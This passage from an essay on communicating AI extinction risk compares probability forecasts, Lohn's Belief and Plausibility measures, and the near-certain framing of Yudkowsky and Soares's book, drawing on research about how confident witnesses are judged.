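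Forecasters have replied that probabilities make people accountable, because others can later check who was right, at least about the events that lead up to a catastrophe. Leaving out the number also doesn't remove the judgment. A government that turns down a $10 billion safeguard against a $10 trillion disaster is acting as though the safeguard lowers the chance of disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whether or not anyone writes that down. Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast an event with no precedent when they assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty is also a reason to want policies that help if the risk is high.

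The two sides are closer on publication than the essay's title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not ask forecasters to stop publishing. They want each forecast to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, and they praise the tournament for providing one. They also support forecasts of nearer events, such as effects on jobs, where a forecaster can build a relevant track record. They reject the bare average of a survey, which is also the form most likely to reach a headline. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". A speaker who agrees with him can still publish an estimate if she labels it a guess.

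Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes keeping the probability but also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose a die has three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Going by the visible faces, the chance of a star is one in three. But only one face in six is certain to have a star, and as many as four in six could have one. Lohn calls the one-sixth "Belief" and the four-sixths "Plausibility", and the gap between them represents ignorance.

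Applied to AI, an expert divides 100% between certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two:

probability = certainty for ÷ (certainty for + certainty against)

An expert who assigns 25% of her belief to catastrophe, 75% to no catastrophe and 0% to "don't know" gives catastrophe a probability of 25%. An expert with shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% gives the same probability, because the "don't know" share is left out, even though she knows almost nothing. Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk of extinction at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could find the evidence for catastrophe equally strong and differ only in how strong they find the evidence against it.

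The two questions are worth asking, and officials could start putting them to experts now. The numbers are less promising for public use. Lohn concedes that they try to quantify the unknowable, just as a probability does, and that analysts have had less practice with them. They would also be easy to misunderstand when repeated. The expert who knows almost nothing has a Plausibility of 99.7%, and the headline "Expert: AI extinction 99.7% plausible" would badly misrepresent her views. "I put it at 25%, but I have hardly any evidence either way" conveys the same view with less risk of misleading people.

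### Near-certainty

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. The title works well as a warning because it names the outcome and opens with the condition, so anyone who quotes it in full repeats the "if". It omits the book's qualification that the builders would be using something like today's methods, and it gives no date.

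It also contains no hedge, because its authors don't think one is warranted. If they offered 10% to seem reasonable, they would be telling people something they don't believe. In an essay that year, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged others to state their fears plainly and without embarrassment, and reported that in his experience politicians respond better to people who do. Soares is an advocate, but he has had more of these conversations than most of his critics.

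Whether the evidence supports near-certainty is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the route to it isn't. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules. But that prediction rests on long experience with melting ice. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the same technology's failures will be recoverable.

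Others who worry about AI fear that such confidence damages credibility, and research on witnesses partly supports them. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that mock jurors found confident witnesses more believable than hesitant ones until the witnesses turned out to be wrong about something. An error then did more damage if the witness had been sure of that point, and the hesitant witness could end up seeming more credible. Nobody can check the central claim about superintelligence until someone builds it, so audiences will judge the people making that claim by their smaller claims, about dates or what the next model will do. Someone who is nearly certain of the outcome can say so and still hedge the smaller claims.

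A researcher who estimates a 10% chance that AI kills everyone can't honestly use the book's title as her own claim, however effective it is. She can still support the same treaty as Yudkowsky and Soares and give her 10% estimate as the reason, since that much risk may be enough to justify it.
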